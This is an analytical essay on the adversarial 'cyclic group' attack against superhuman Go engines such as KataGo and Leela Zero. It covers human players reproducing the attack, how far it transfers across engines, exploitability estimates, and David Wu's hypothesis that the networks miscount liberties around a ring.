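The two wins at 100,000 visits show that a person can beat these engines at settings where, according to Wang and colleagues, even top professionals normally cannot. The team published one game against each engine without saying how many were attempted, so a win rate can't be calculated. The KataGo game used a newer network that Wu had trained for a tournament, which FAR AI expected to be at least as strong as Latest.

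The KGS series is the best evidence of reliability. Pelrine captured the ring in all 15 games, including the one he lost, in which JBXKata005 had enough points elsewhere to win. This puts the true capture rate above 78% by the same method. These intervals do not account for a human player improving during a series.

The engine's ordinary advantage counts for little once it builds a ring, as the handicap games show. A 6-dan player would normally receive about three stones from a 9-dan opponent. Pelrine gave nine, so he started about twelve stones worse off than in a fair match, if the American and KGS ranks are comparable. FAR AI notes that a top human given nine stones would win virtually every game against any human or machine. The handicap made the opening harder because Black's stones were already all over the board, so the bot had his inner group surrounded from the start, before he could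 shape the ring. He still captured the ring, and JBXKata005 resigned at move 227.

### Why Pelrine did better than the program

Pelrine won six of his nine games against Leela Zero, while the adversary won about one in sixteen. The comparison isn't fair, because Leela Zero used 4,096 visits against Pelrine and up to 40,000 against the adversary.

An experiment with KataGo gives some idea of how much a longer search could help. Wang and colleagues took ten games that an earlier version of the adversary had won against KataGo at 1,600 visits. In each game, they found the last position where KataGo could still win and let it search for longer. It ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, and in five with 50,000.

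If Leela Zero benefited equally, Pelrine's 67% would fall to about 42%. The estimate is crude because it applies results from a handful of KataGo positions to a different engine, and some of the unsolved positions had only inconclusive answers. But it suggests that the difference in search explains part of the gap, though probably not most of it. Pelrine's win at 100,000 visits also shows that deeper search does not always protect Leela Zero.

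Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the lower end of Pelrine's interval (30%) is above the upper end of the adversary's (11.6%). But nine games are too few to show how much better he did.

Part of the difference must come from ordinary skill. Pelrine ranks more than 20 grades above the adversary, so he is much better at counting a race, defending territory and answering threats. That skill alone would not beat Leela Zero, but it helps him exploit the engine's mistake.

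He could also respond to Leela Zero's actual moves, while the adversary kept predicting KataGo's replies. The experienced player in the discussion under FAR AI's post, who had watched both the program and human attackers, said that even after reaching a winning position, the adversary often makes several mistakes that would let the victim escape, and KataGo usually fails to punish them. According to the player, once human attackers are winning, they almost always shut down the opponent's remaining chances. During the setup, they also tend to prefer moves that leave an unsuspecting opponent fewer ways to ruin the plan by accident.

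This fits the results well and would explain how the same idea could fail when the adversary tried it and succeed when Pelrine did, but it is one observer's judgement and not a measurement. The existing games are not enough to separate the effect of this flexibility from that of his greater strength. Separating them would require players of different ranks to try the attack on Leela Zero at the same number of visits, preferably 40,000, so that their results could be compared with the adversary's.

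### An idea or a memorised sequence

Go engines have had exploitable weaknesses before. In the discussion under the essay, Tony Wang mentions Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, a complicated opening sequence that engines used to misplay. He says developers have since dealt with it in top programs. Another known trick is to find a game that an engine lost and replay the important moves. Wang writes that, to the team's knowledge, the cyclic attack was the first to beat top programs consistently without repeating specific sequences, even when the programs used substantial search.

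Pelrine used the same plan in all four games, knowing that the engine would neglect a threatened ring, but no fixed series of moves fits them all. Against KataGo and Leela Zero he played White and built his inner group near the top right, but it was ready at move 36 in one game and move 61 in the other. In a published even game against JBXKata005 he played Black and used the lower right. The nine-stone game started from a position that could not have occurred in the others.

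Tseng (2025), a later paper by members of the same team, describes the attack as consistent enough that people can understand and copy it, and novices can learn to defend against it. Pelrine also copied another of the team's attacks by hand, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. In both cases a human worked out the principle from a program's games, even though nobody had programmed that principle into it.

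The adversary had learned its plan along with habits suited to playing KataGo. Pelrine could keep the plan and replace the habits with his own judgement, without training against Leela Zero for thousands of games. His results make it unlikely that Leela Zero held up against the adversary mainly because it evaluates cyclic groups correctly. They do not show that the plan is enough by itself, because he combined it with expert play.

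### Press coverage and the dispute over credit

The *Financial Times* (2023) made the story public in February 2023 under the headline *Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI*. The article presented the result as a reversal of the computer victory of 2016. It said that a computer program had found the weakness and suggested the tactics, and that Pelrine had played without direct computer support. The American Go Association shared the report with its members.

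Some news reports were unclear about which program Pelrine had beaten. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board* reported that he beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games, without distinguishing the customised KGS bot from KataGo itself. RobertJasiek had to ask the forum which engine had lost, because the newspaper article did not make this plain.

The *Financial Times* was only partly right to call the flaw previously unknown. Wu recalled in the forum thread that he had tested several engines on cyclic groups around 2020 or 2021, when people first noticed the weakness. The adversary provided a reliable way to reach such positions from an empty board. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, although the public had used KataGo for years.

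In *David beats Go-liath*, Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of current AI, took the result as a reminder that deep learning does not guarantee conceptual depth. He quoted Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper on the attack, who had told the *Financial Times* that people had been too quick to credit machines with superhuman intelligence. The games support the narrower claim that an engine can be superhuman in ordinary play and still not properly understand when a ring of stones is in danger.

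People also disagreed about whether Pelrine deserved credit for beating the engines. One commenter under the essay objected that its framing gave humans too much credit, because they had merely carried out a strategy that an expensive KataGo-style training run had found.

The essay's author compared this to preparing for a chess game against Magnus Carlsen. If a player used a computer to study Carlsen's games, found a refutation of one of his favourite openings and won with it, most people would say the player had beaten Carlsen. They would say the same if the refutation had come from a friend or an opening book. The commenter replied that the case would be borderline if the player had found the trick by querying a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times.

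The comparison holds for the games themselves. The adversary and the people who built it discovered the attack, but Pelrine chose every move, and the published positions show him making choices that no prepared list of moves could have covered. The comparison is weaker for repeated wins, because Carlsen would abandon an opening after losing with it, whereas a frozen engine can lose to the same idea fifteen times without learning. A human opponent of KataGo's usual strength would probably not have lost the second game in the same way.

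The objection about simulation also applies much better to KataGo than to Leela Zero, because the adversary had trained only against KataGo. When Pelrine beat Leela Zero, he was using a strategy developed against a different engine.

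## Evidence from other engines, and how independent they are

People besides Pelrine have also used the attack on engines other than KataGo. Wang and colleagues report wins against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) adds Golaxy. Sai is a research engine. FineArt, which belongs to the Chinese company Tencent, and Golaxy, which belongs to Beijing Shenke Technology, are closed-source. David Wu found the same blind spot in MiniGo, another open replication of AlphaZero.

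The evidence ranges from hundreds of games for some engines to a few positions in a video for others. The seven engines also have much in common, so their results should not be counted as separate confirmations.

### The evidence for each engine

| Engine | Games won by the program | Games won by people | Positions misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 973 of 1,000 | Yes, with published records | Yes, in many games |
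| Leela Zero | 8 of 132 | Yes, with published records | Yes, in Wu's tests |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 of 142 | Reported without details | Yes, in Wu's tests |
| FineArt | None reported | Reported, with an example game | Yes, in a video |
| Sai | None reported | Reported, with an example game | None reported |
| Golaxy | None reported | Claimed, with no game cited | Yes, in a video |
| MiniGo | None reported | None reported | Yes, in Wu's tests |

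The figure for KataGo is for its Latest network at 4,096 visits per move. KataGo's developers have since trained it on positions with cyclic groups, but this has not removed the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary that won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network at 65,536 visits per move.

Among the other engines, the evidence is strongest for Leela Zero, which has lost to both the program and Pelrine. Wu's tests also suggest that it has the weakness. The evidence for ELF OpenGo is nearly as strong. Its five losses to the program are enough to establish the weakness, although the human wins against it are reported without details.

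Most of the evidence for Sai and FineArt comes from human wins. Wang and colleagues mention these wins in one sentence, as part of a list of results that other people have reproduced, and the team has elsewhere pointed to one example game against each engine. Their paper doesn't specify who played, how many attempts they made or how much search the engines used. People tend to publicise wins and forget failures, so these reports cannot give a win rate. A single win would still be remarkable against an engine at full strength, but less so against a version that a server had limited to fast, shallow play.

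The claim about Golaxy is weaker. Tseng and colleagues list it among the engines vulnerable to the attack, but their reference for Golaxy is the product's own website, and Wang and colleagues leave it out of their list of human wins. The remaining evidence is a video on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, which shows KataGo, Golaxy and FineArt misjudging several positions with rings. The video's maker seems to know the attack well. Tony Wang noted that this person also appeared to have beaten several versions of KataGo by hand while giving them a nine-stone handicap.

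Wang said his team had not confirmed the video's results, and that an engine misjudging test positions does not necessarily mean anyone can beat it from an empty board. At that point the evidence on FineArt also came only from the video, and the team was trying to get access to the engine. The published paper later listed a human win against FineArt. That win makes a successful attack on Golaxy more likely, since the video showed both engines making the same kind of mistake, but it does not show that the attack works in a game against Golaxy.

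The evidence on both Chinese engines dates from 2023. Their owners can retrain them without announcing it, so the old results are weak evidence of how today's versions would do.

Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo by entering particular positions by hand and reading the policy and value outputs. He reported that all three "very massively misevaluate" cyclic groups, as KataGo does, but gave no count of the positions or errors. As KataGo's creator, he has some interest in showing that other engines share its flaw. But all three engines are open, so anyone can repeat the test, and two of them have lost games to the attack. His report on MiniGo is therefore credible, though it comes from one person.

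### Why a misjudged position counts for less than a win

To win from an empty board, an attacker has to get the ring built, the engine has to overlook the danger until it is too late, and the attacker has to complete the capture while holding enough territory elsewhere. The chance of winning this way is the product

$$P(\text{win}) = P(\text{ring}) \times P(\text{missed}) \times P(\text{finished})$$

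where each factor assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose an engine allows a ring in one game in ten, misses the danger in eight out of ten of those games, and faces an attacker who then finishes three times out of four. The attacker wins 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 6% of games, which is about the adversary's rate against Leela Zero. These inputs are invented, but they show how an engine can misjudge most rings and still win nearly every game. A test position gives information only about the middle factor.

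Wang and colleagues also point out that an engine that searches more deeply might lose less often because it builds fewer rings, whether or not it can recognise a dangerous one.

Wu's tests also looked at the networks' immediate predictions, which search can correct, though the amount of search needed varies widely. Wang and colleagues took six positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance, only three moves before the capture. With 500,000 visits it found a correct move in five of them, and with 2.5 million in the sixth. They then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move and gave it a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. A bad prediction from the network therefore does not show how much search is needed to correct it.

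The choice of positions also matters, because every engine misjudges some positions and someone making a video about a flaw will naturally pick clear examples of it. A more convincing test would give the engine each position twice, once unchanged and once with a stone changed to break the ring. If the engine judged only the version with the broken ring correctly, the ring would be the likely cause.

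Wu's test positions are more direct evidence than the adversary's low win rates that the engines share an error. Leela Zero may have won most of its games against the adversary because its style happened to spoil the setup. Testing every engine on the same finished ring removes that difference. The games, however, are better evidence that an attacker can exploit the error.

### What the engines share

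Results from a second engine add evidence only to the extent that they could have differed from the first engine's. Tseng and colleagues note that the open engines follow the same basic training method as AlphaZero. According to *Vision transformer*, the project's page on its later experiments, KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt also all use convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues are more cautious about the closed engines, Golaxy and FineArt, saying only that they "likely" follow the same design principles as the rest.

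The software and training runs differ more. Wu wrote KataGo separately from Facebook's ELF OpenGo and the volunteers' Leela Zero. Each project started from a network with random weights and generated much or all of its own training data, so a programming error in KataGo or a chance flaw from its training would not appear in the other two.

KataGo's design also differs in several details, including some hand-made inputs to its network. One of these marks stones that the opponent can capture in a *ladder*, a diagonal chase across the board that early engines often misread. Wang and colleagues say that KataGo's changes protect it from some weaknesses already known in other engines, which is partly why they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. The changes neither prevented nor caused the problem with rings, since ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero lack them and also misjudge rings.

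Sai is much less independent. Go programmers generally describe it as a fork of Leela Zero, meaning that it began as a modified copy of that project's code. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who created Leela Zero, also co-wrote the paper that introduced Sai. Sai's network was trained separately, so it could have learned to handle rings even though Leela Zero did not. But a win against it is weaker evidence than a win against an engine that another team wrote from scratch.

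Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo may be linked through their training data. After Facebook released ELF's network in 2018, the Leela Zero project appears to have added games played by that network to its training set. These games would not necessarily pass on ELF's wrong evaluations, because their records include the actual winner. If ELF evaluated a ring as safe and then lost it, Leela Zero's value output would learn from the loss. The policy output is more likely to reproduce ELF's errors, because it learns to imitate the moves that ELF's search favored. And if ELF's games rarely featured a threatened ring, adding them would not fill the same gap in Leela Zero's own games.

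FineArt might be the most informative engine if its training history were public. It was already competing in early 2017, months before DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, so its first versions probably learned from human games, as AlphaGo's did. If those games still influenced the version that people later beat, self-play alone could not explain its blind spot. But human games would not necessarily have taught it about rings, since large threatened rings are rare in them too. Outsiders cannot check how much of the early training remained by 2023.

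The engines shared weaknesses before anyone trained the adversary. One was the Flying Dagger opening, which KataGo's developers dealt with by training on positions they built by hand. Tseng and colleagues later trained a new engine from scratch, without those positions and with a different kind of network. According to *Vision transformer*, it misplayed the same opening and lost the game to the professional Ryan Li. Nobody had copied the mistake into the new engine, so something in the method or in Go itself must have made it likely.

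### How many confirmations there are

The number of confirmations depends on which explanation they are meant to rule out. ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero are strong evidence that the flaw does not come from KataGo's own code or one unlucky training run. They may share some training games, so a cautious reader could count them as one and a half confirmations instead of two. Sai adds very little evidence beyond Leela Zero. MiniGo is a further confirmation if Wu's tests are right, and FineArt is another if the reported win took place at full strength. Golaxy is weaker evidence. JBXKata005, the bot that Pelrine beat on KGS, adds nothing because it runs KataGo.

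The six other engines therefore provide perhaps three or four reasonably independent confirmations, enough to reject the idea that the flaw is peculiar to KataGo. FAR AI says that its adversary "apparently exploits a weakness common across several Go AI systems", but "apparently" now seems too cautious for Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

The same engines provide almost no evidence about whether convolutional networks or AlphaZero's training method causes the flaw. All the open ones have both features and the closed ones probably do, so another engine of the same type would be expected to fail under either explanation. Separating the two causes would require testing an engine that has only one of these features.

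### An AlphaZero replica with an unidentified weakness

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the closest thing these engines have to a common ancestor, and a program has exploited a replica of it too. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues set out to measure how badly a game-playing agent can do against the worst possible opponent. They froze the agent, which turned the two-player game into a learning problem for one player. Their attacker trained much as Wang and colleagues' adversary did, though the two teams developed their methods independently.

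The quantity that Timbers and colleagues estimate is called *exploitability*. For a game like Go, it is

$$E = \frac{u_B + u_W}{2}$$

Here *u*<sub>B</sub> is the average result of the best possible attacker when it plays Black against the agent, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, and *u*<sub>W</sub> is the same for White. Averaging over the two colours cancels any advantage that one colour has under perfect play, so a perfect player has an exploitability of zero. Nobody can compute the best attacker for a game as large as Go. But any trained attacker does at most as well as the best one, so its average result is a lower bound on *E*.

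If the attacker's win rates against the AlphaZero replica average over both colours, its 90% without search gives a lower bound on exploitability of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, and its 65% at 800 visits gives 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. The original adversary's 97.3% against KataGo at 4,096 visits gives about 0.95. Its 6.1% against Leela Zero gives −0.88, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative. Leela Zero's losses to the adversary still point to a flaw, but they do not show that an attacker can win more often than it loses. Pelrine's six wins in nine games suggest that one can, and they give a bound of about 0.33, though the sample is very small.

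The replica closely matches the original AlphaZero. Timbers and colleagues told Wang's team privately that they had used the original code and the full training length, and that in their tests its strength matched that of the original runs. The replica's strength at 800 visits is hard to compare with that of human players, because Wang and colleagues had to estimate it through chains of matches with much weaker programs or older versions of AlphaGo.

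There is no good evidence that the replica lost to cyclic groups. An earlier version of the paper, *Approximate exploitability* (2020), describes a Go exploit that targets scoring at the end of the game, which sounds more like the trick of getting KataGo to pass too early. Adam Gleave thought the replica's weakness was different from the cyclic-group weakness, because the final position printed in that version did not look like the result of capturing a large ring. But a single final position without the moves that led to it is weak evidence, and the attack behind the 2022 results may not be the one that version describes.

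The replica that Timbers and colleagues attacked might also misjudge cyclic groups, since an attacker that already wins with one exploit gains little by finding another. Their result therefore supports the broad claim that engines of this type have exploitable flaws, but it should not count as further confirmation of the cyclic-group flaw.

### What agreement between engines is worth

Go players often use engines to review their games, and someone who doubts one engine's verdict may check another. Suppose a player thinks a ring has a 50% chance of being safe, and consults three engines that are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, three verdicts of "safe" would raise the odds to 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. But if all three engines rate every large ring as safe, the player should still think the chance is 50%, because the engines would give the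 same verdict for a doomed ring.

More generally, let *s* be the share of positions that every engine misjudges for a common reason, and let *r* be the chance that an engine misjudges any other position for reasons of its own. The chance that all *n* engines are wrong is

$$s + (1-s)\,r^n$$

If *s* and *r* are both 1 in 2,000, one engine is wrong in about 1 in 1,000 positions. Three engines are all wrong in about 1 in 2,000, and adding more engines makes practically no difference. If their errors were fully independent at the same overall rate, all three would be wrong in only 1 in a billion positions.

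An error rate of 1 in 2,000 is still excellent for ordinary analysis, where agreement between engines remains useful. But an attacker who steers every game toward a cyclic group can make the shared error appear in most games, however rare it is in normal play.

A weaker source that makes different mistakes can be more useful in such positions. Pelrine's annotations suggest that any strong human player would easily spot a threatened ring. A network trained on different games can also help, as the passing attack shows. Shortly before the end of those games, KataGo's prediction of the final score was typically wrong by more than 220 points, while the adversary's was off by about two. The adversary is a terrible Go player in general, but it had trained on thousands of games of this type.

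Keeping an engine closed also protects it less if it shares errors with open engines. A company can deny outsiders the access that the original adversary needed for training, but an attacker can train against a private copy of an open engine and then play the closed one. Wang and colleagues warn of this route, and if the reported win over FineArt is genuine, people have already used it against a commercial engine.

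Even poor transfer can be enough if the attacker is free to keep trying. At the adversary's 6.1% win rate against Leela Zero, the chance of at least one win in *n* games is

$$1-(1-0.061)^n$$

The chance of at least one win passes 50% at 12 games and reaches about 96% at 50, provided that the engine stays the same and the games are independent. Such a low win rate per game would be hopeless in a tournament, but it would be a serious threat where a single success does the damage.

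The owner of a closed engine has some advantages. The attack is public, so the owner can test for it and train the engine on examples. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes little effort compared with finding a new one. Their new adversaries got past such defences by training directly against the defended networks, which an outsider cannot do with a closed engine. But the outsider could train against an open engine with a similar defence, then try the new attack on the closed one.

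## The liberty-counting explanation

Engines from separate projects misjudge rings in the same way, so the cause is probably something they share. In the discussion under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, David Wu suggested that the networks count a group's liberties by passing partial totals from stone to stone. This gives the right count for a group that branches, but on a group that loops it counts the same liberties repeatedly. A network that did this would rate a doomed ring as very safe, as these engines do.

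He was more than 70% confident in the broader claim that the weakness comes mainly from the limits of convolutional networks and the scarcity of large rings in training games. He offered the counting rule itself "without explicit evidence or confirmation". The broader claim is now in doubt because an engine without a convolutional network is also vulnerable to the attack, but convolutional engines might still miscount in the way he describes.

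### Passing counts from stone to stone

A convolutional network works on a stack of board-sized grids of numbers, called channels. KataGo's Latest network has 256 of them at each layer. A typical convolution computes the number at each point from the previous layer's numbers at that point and its eight neighbours, so information moves at most one point per convolution. Wu compares this to a game of telephone. Each of KataGo's blocks contains two such convolutions, so over 40 blocks a signal can travel about 80 points, which is far enough to go around most rings more than once.

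The layers do not share weights, so the network has to learn the relay separately at each one. Wu thinks a running total is the easiest method for it to learn. Suppose a stone has an empty point to its north, and its eastern neighbour passes it a count of three liberties from further east. The network adds the stone's own liberty and passes a count of four to the western neighbour. If the western neighbour has passed a count of one from its side, the network passes a count of two to the east. It passes no count for this group to an enemy stone in the south.

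This works on any group shaped like a tree, where exactly one path connects any two stones, because each liberty reaches each stone by only one route. On a ring there are two routes, and a message can also return to the stone where it started and go around again.

Small loops should cause no trouble. A few layers are enough to cover the stones around a one-point eye, such loops appear constantly in ordinary games, and the network has to recognise eyes anyway.

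### A worked example

The rule below illustrates the idea. Nobody has measured such a rule in a real network. Let *l*(*i*) be the number of liberties next to stone *i*, and assume that no empty point touches two stones of the group. At each step, stone *i* sends its neighbour *j* the message

$$m(i \to j) = l(i) + \sum_{k \neq j} m(k \to i)$$

Here *k* runs over the other stones of the group next to *i*, and the messages on the right-hand side come from the previous step. All messages start at zero. A stone's estimate for the whole group is its own liberties plus the sum of the latest messages from its neighbours.

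Take a chain of 20 stones, numbered from one end to the other, with one liberty each at stones 1, 6, 11 and 16. Then take a ring of 20 stones, such as the outline of a six-by-six square, with four liberties at the same intervals. Stone 3 arrives at these estimates:

| Steps | Chain | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 |
| 40 | 4 | 16 |

On the chain, the estimates settle at four, the correct number, because messages stop when they reach an end. On the ring, after 20 steps, each neighbour's message has collected the liberties of the entire ring, so stone 3 receives a count of four from the left and four from the right. Every further lap adds another four from each side. After 40 steps, every stone's estimate is at least 16, and the estimate for a stone with a liberty of its own is 17. In 80 steps, about the most that Latest can perform, stone 3's estimate would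 reach 32.

The ring's estimate at stone 3 is briefly correct around step 10, when messages from both sides have met at the far side. But no single stopping point would work for every group, because stone 3 on the chain needs 13 steps to receive information about all four liberties, and larger rings need more steps than this one.

A real network would not produce such clean numbers, since it also has steps that cut off or rescale values. An overcount smaller than fourfold could also cause a mistake. A ring with four liberties is in serious trouble in a race against stones with six, but if the network doubled the ring's count to eight, the ring would appear safe enough to ignore a move.

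### Remembering which stones a count has visited

Wu contrasts two ways to define a group's liberties. The first is the number of empty points next to the group. The second starts at a single stone, counts the empty points beside it, adds the empty points beside each neighbouring stone of the same colour, and continues outward without going straight back to the previous stone. It also makes a deduction when an empty point touches the group from several sides.

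The set is the more elegant definition, but the sum is simpler to compute. Programmers who write code to explore a network of points often make the corresponding mistake of forgetting to record which points the program has visited, so their code fails when it meets a loop. With that record, the sum gives the same answer as the set.

In the worked example, the stones could pass along a list of liberties instead of a total. Each stone would merge the lists it received and remove duplicates. Once every list on the ring contained the same four liberties, further laps would not change them.

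A complete list takes much more memory than a total. For every stone, the network would have to store a yes-or-no mark for each of the board's 361 points, instead of one number for each direction. Latest has only 256 channels for everything it computes. A network could use less memory, perhaps by marking one stone on each ring as the place where counting stops, but it would have to find the ring first. Either method would use up channels and layers for very little gain, because large threatened rings are rare in ordinary training.

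A bigger network does not seem to solve the problem by itself. Wang and colleagues ran the original adversary against a 60-block KataGo network from just before the developers introduced seeded self-play, in which some training games start from ring positions. The network used 200 visits per move and lost all 50 games. If Wu is right, extra layers may even let information about liberties travel around the ring more times.

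KataGo's whole-board averages mix the liberties of every group, so they do not easily solve this problem. To count one group's liberties from these averages, the network would first have to exclude all the other groups, and a board can hold dozens.

### Breaking the ring

Edited positions provide the best evidence that the loop itself matters. Wu took positions in which the adversary was fooling KataGo and changed them so that the surrounding group no longer formed a loop. KataGo stopped misjudging them, even when Wu preserved the other tactically important features.

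The edit must open the ring without letting the stones inside escape. A pattern called a crosscut does both:

```
X O
O X
```

Neither colour is connected here. A crosscut in a black ring breaks the loop, but it gives the white stones inside no way out.

Wu illustrated three cases. In case A, a group surrounds enemy stones and links back to itself. In cases B and C, a group surrounds enemy stones but does not close the loop. KataGo consistently had trouble with positions like A and none with positions like B and C. It made no difference whether most of the group's liberties lay outside it or between it and the inner stones. Wu did not say how many positions he tried.

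Wang and colleagues made more tightly controlled comparisons and published the boards. They built a simple position with a doomed ring, then swapped the colours of a few stones to break it. The swap didn't change the score, the best moves, the liberty count of any stone, or which groups were alive or dead. Many KataGo networks nevertheless evaluated the two boards very differently. Changing the colour of one stone in a position from a human game against KataGo had the same effect, although the real score changed by at most a point.

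The true liberty counts were identical on both boards, so a network that counted correctly should not have changed its evaluation so much. The fight was also the same, so difficulty with big, complicated fights is unlikely to explain the change on its own.

KataGo might not be overcounting liberties. It might instead have learned to treat a large closed loop as a sign of safety, without counting. Training would reward this shortcut too if most large loops in ordinary games belong to groups that are safe for other reasons.

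Testing rings of different sizes could help separate the explanations. In the worked example, messages complete more laps around a small ring than a large one in the same number of layers, so the overcount should be worse on the small ring if both have the same number of liberties. A simple "loops are safe" shortcut would not be expected to produce this pattern. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

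### Traces inside KataGo

Wang and colleagues also looked for signs of the error in KataGo's *activations*, the numbers a network computes at each layer. They compared nine networks from KataGo's training history: Latest, four earlier networks and four later ones. The last two had trained partly on seeded games.

On a position with a ring, those two networks differed from Latest much more than the others did. The newest stayed close to Latest until about layer 11, then gradually diverged, and the difference became pronounced around layer 21. The researchers took this as a sign that the misjudgement arises in the later layers.

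At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels stood out because they differed across the entire board. The same channels stood out when the researchers used only Latest and compared a ring with its broken version. The difference was fainter but still clear when the ring was safe anyway. As a control, the researchers moved one stone in a position whose ring was already broken, without changing anything important. The channels showed nothing unusual, so they don't react to every small edit.

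But a channel can respond to a ring without helping to count liberties. Wang and colleagues say that these channels may not be the root cause, because the networks begin to diverge several layers earlier. A channel that tracks which player is ahead could also change across the whole board when the evaluation flips for any reason. The analysis therefore identifies a correlate of the error but not the rule the network uses to count liberties, and it covers only KataGo.

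The depth at which the networks diverge is compatible with Wu's account. By layer 21 a signal can have travelled about 40 points, enough to go around a fairly large ring. But a network might also need that many layers for other complicated judgements.

Showing that a channel causes a judgement requires changing the channel and checking the output. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) did this in Leela Zero for ladders, which are diagonal chases across the board. It used 50 pairs of boards, identical except that one had a stone further along the diagonal that would let the chased stones escape. The network typically gave the move that continues the chase a probability of about 40% without this stone and 3% with it.

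The experimenters then ran the network on the board without the escape stone while copying in selected activations from the other board. They measured the effect as

$$\frac{L_{\text{copied}} - L_{\text{without}}}{L_{\text{with}} - L_{\text{without}}}$$

where *L* is the logarithm of the probability of the chasing move. A result of 0 means that the copied numbers made no difference, and 1 means that they accounted for all of it. Copying a single channel in the first five layers gave 0.80, while the next most important channel gave only 0.16.

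Researchers could run the same test on the paired boards from Wang and colleagues by copying the layer-26 channels from the broken-ring board into the ring board and checking whether KataGo's evaluation recovers. If it did, the channels would be part of the cause, but researchers would still need to trace how the network computes them.

Haoxing Du, who studied Leela Zero's network at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did not look into the ring attack. She wrote in the discussion under the essay that one group had worked on a problem related to liberty counting but hadn't got very far. She thought a rough explanation of the attack was probably not hard to find. No interpretability study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have worked out how a Go network counts liberties.

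### KataGo already receives some of the counts

*There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* questions whether liberty counting fully explains the failure, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has interior liberties. Wu replied that this supports his hypothesis, because if KataGo handles interior liberties without a large loop but fails with one, the loop must make the difference. He is right about that, but KataGo's inputs raise a harder problem.

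In the version of KataGo that Wu described in 2020, the input marks every stone whose group has exactly one, two or three liberties, so the network does not have to compute these counts. The input does not distinguish higher numbers. The marks help because engines sometimes fail to detect that an opponent is about to capture a very large group, as Wang and colleagues report.

The marks cannot correct an overcount while the ring has four or more liberties. But KataGo makes some of its fatal mistakes when the ring has fewer. In the six shortest traps that Wang and colleagues sampled, the capture came only three moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it. The attacker plays two of those moves and KataGo one, and each stone fills at most one liberty. The ring therefore had at most three liberties after the mistake, and KataGo's input contained the correct number. A simple miscount of liberties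 cannot explain why KataGo still misjudged the ring.

In comments under *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu expects networks to track something closer to what he calls fighting liberties, the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of them an eye, and the opponent must make a connection before safely filling the other. The capture takes three moves, so the group has three fighting liberties. The number can also depend on a ko or on which enemy group is in the race, so an exact count of ordinary liberties in the input would not determine it.

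He also believes that the networks make the same mistake with eyes, and he recommended that researchers study eyes first. A network that passed partial eye counts around a ring could count two or more eyes for the group. Groups with two eyes are almost always alive in the training games, so this error would make the ring look absolutely safe. An inflated liberty count would have a less consistent effect, because even a group with many liberties can die if it has no eyes and the groups around it are permanently safe.

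Miscounted eyes would explain why the marks do not help sooner. A group with two one-point eyes and no other liberties has exactly two liberties and cannot be captured, so a group marked as having two liberties may be alive. Only the mark for one liberty, which means the group is in atari, rules out two eyes. KataGo's estimated chance of winning often collapses just one move before the capture, when the ring is in atari and the input marks it as having one liberty.

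This account of the collapse is an inference from the published results, and nobody seems to have tested it. Leela Zero is a natural comparison because its input contains no liberty counts. Its users had already found positions where it failed to detect that a large group was in atari. If liberty counts finally correct KataGo's estimates, Leela Zero's should more often stay high until the ring is captured.

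Wu took Leela Zero's errors with large groups as a sign that networks learn "heuristics on top of heuristics" instead of a correct general method. The adversary's early attacks on KataGo support this view, since most of the large groups it captured were not rings. KataGo often made the final mistake itself by filling one of its last two liberties to keep two groups connected. KataGo probably has several faults in how it judges large groups, of which its handling of loops is the most exploitable.

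### Rings with a stone missing

KataGo also misjudges some nearly complete rings. Wang and colleagues found examples with one stone missing and suggested that the network probably still treats them as rings. Under the simplest version of Wu's hypothesis, the gap should stop the messages, so KataGo should count correctly.

The hypothesis can still hold if messages also cross gaps that the ring's owner could close. Go players routinely treat stones as connected when the opponent cannot separate them, and doing the same would be useful for a network that tracks fighting liberties. An enemy stone in the gap, as in a crosscut, would still block the messages.

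In one activation comparison, the channels at layer 26 differed between a complete ring and an incomplete one that its owner could still close. This complicates the explanation because it shows that KataGo does not treat every closable gap as closed. Without a rule for which gaps messages can pass through, the hypothesis could fit almost any result.

### Whether the engines learned what a liberty is

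*There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* says its author had been certain that AlphaGo and its successors understood liberties and the difference between live and dead groups. Go has few concepts, and these are among the most basic. The essay therefore treats KataGo's failure as evidence against the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that different learners tend to converge on the same concepts because those concepts fit the world well.

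One commenter argued more precisely that if natural concepts attract every learner, no learner should settle on a concept that is almost the same but slightly wrong. KataGo seems to have learned such a concept. Its version of a liberty matches the real one almost everywhere in normal play, but much weaker players can exploit the difference to win.

Wu replied that the set and the sum are both simple concepts. Normal games rarely distinguish them, so a small difference in how easy they are to learn can decide which one the network learns. On this view, the network did learn a natural concept, but one natural for a machine that passes numbers between neighbouring points. Another commenter thought the network had almost learned the real concept and that training it to resist attacks would bring it closer.

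The essay left open whether KataGo had one or two bugs that such training could fix or a much wider range of errors. Later results suggest the latter. Tseng and colleagues found that engines trained extensively against ring attacks still lost to rings of a different size or with a different group inside. Humans find these variants about equally easy to defend against.

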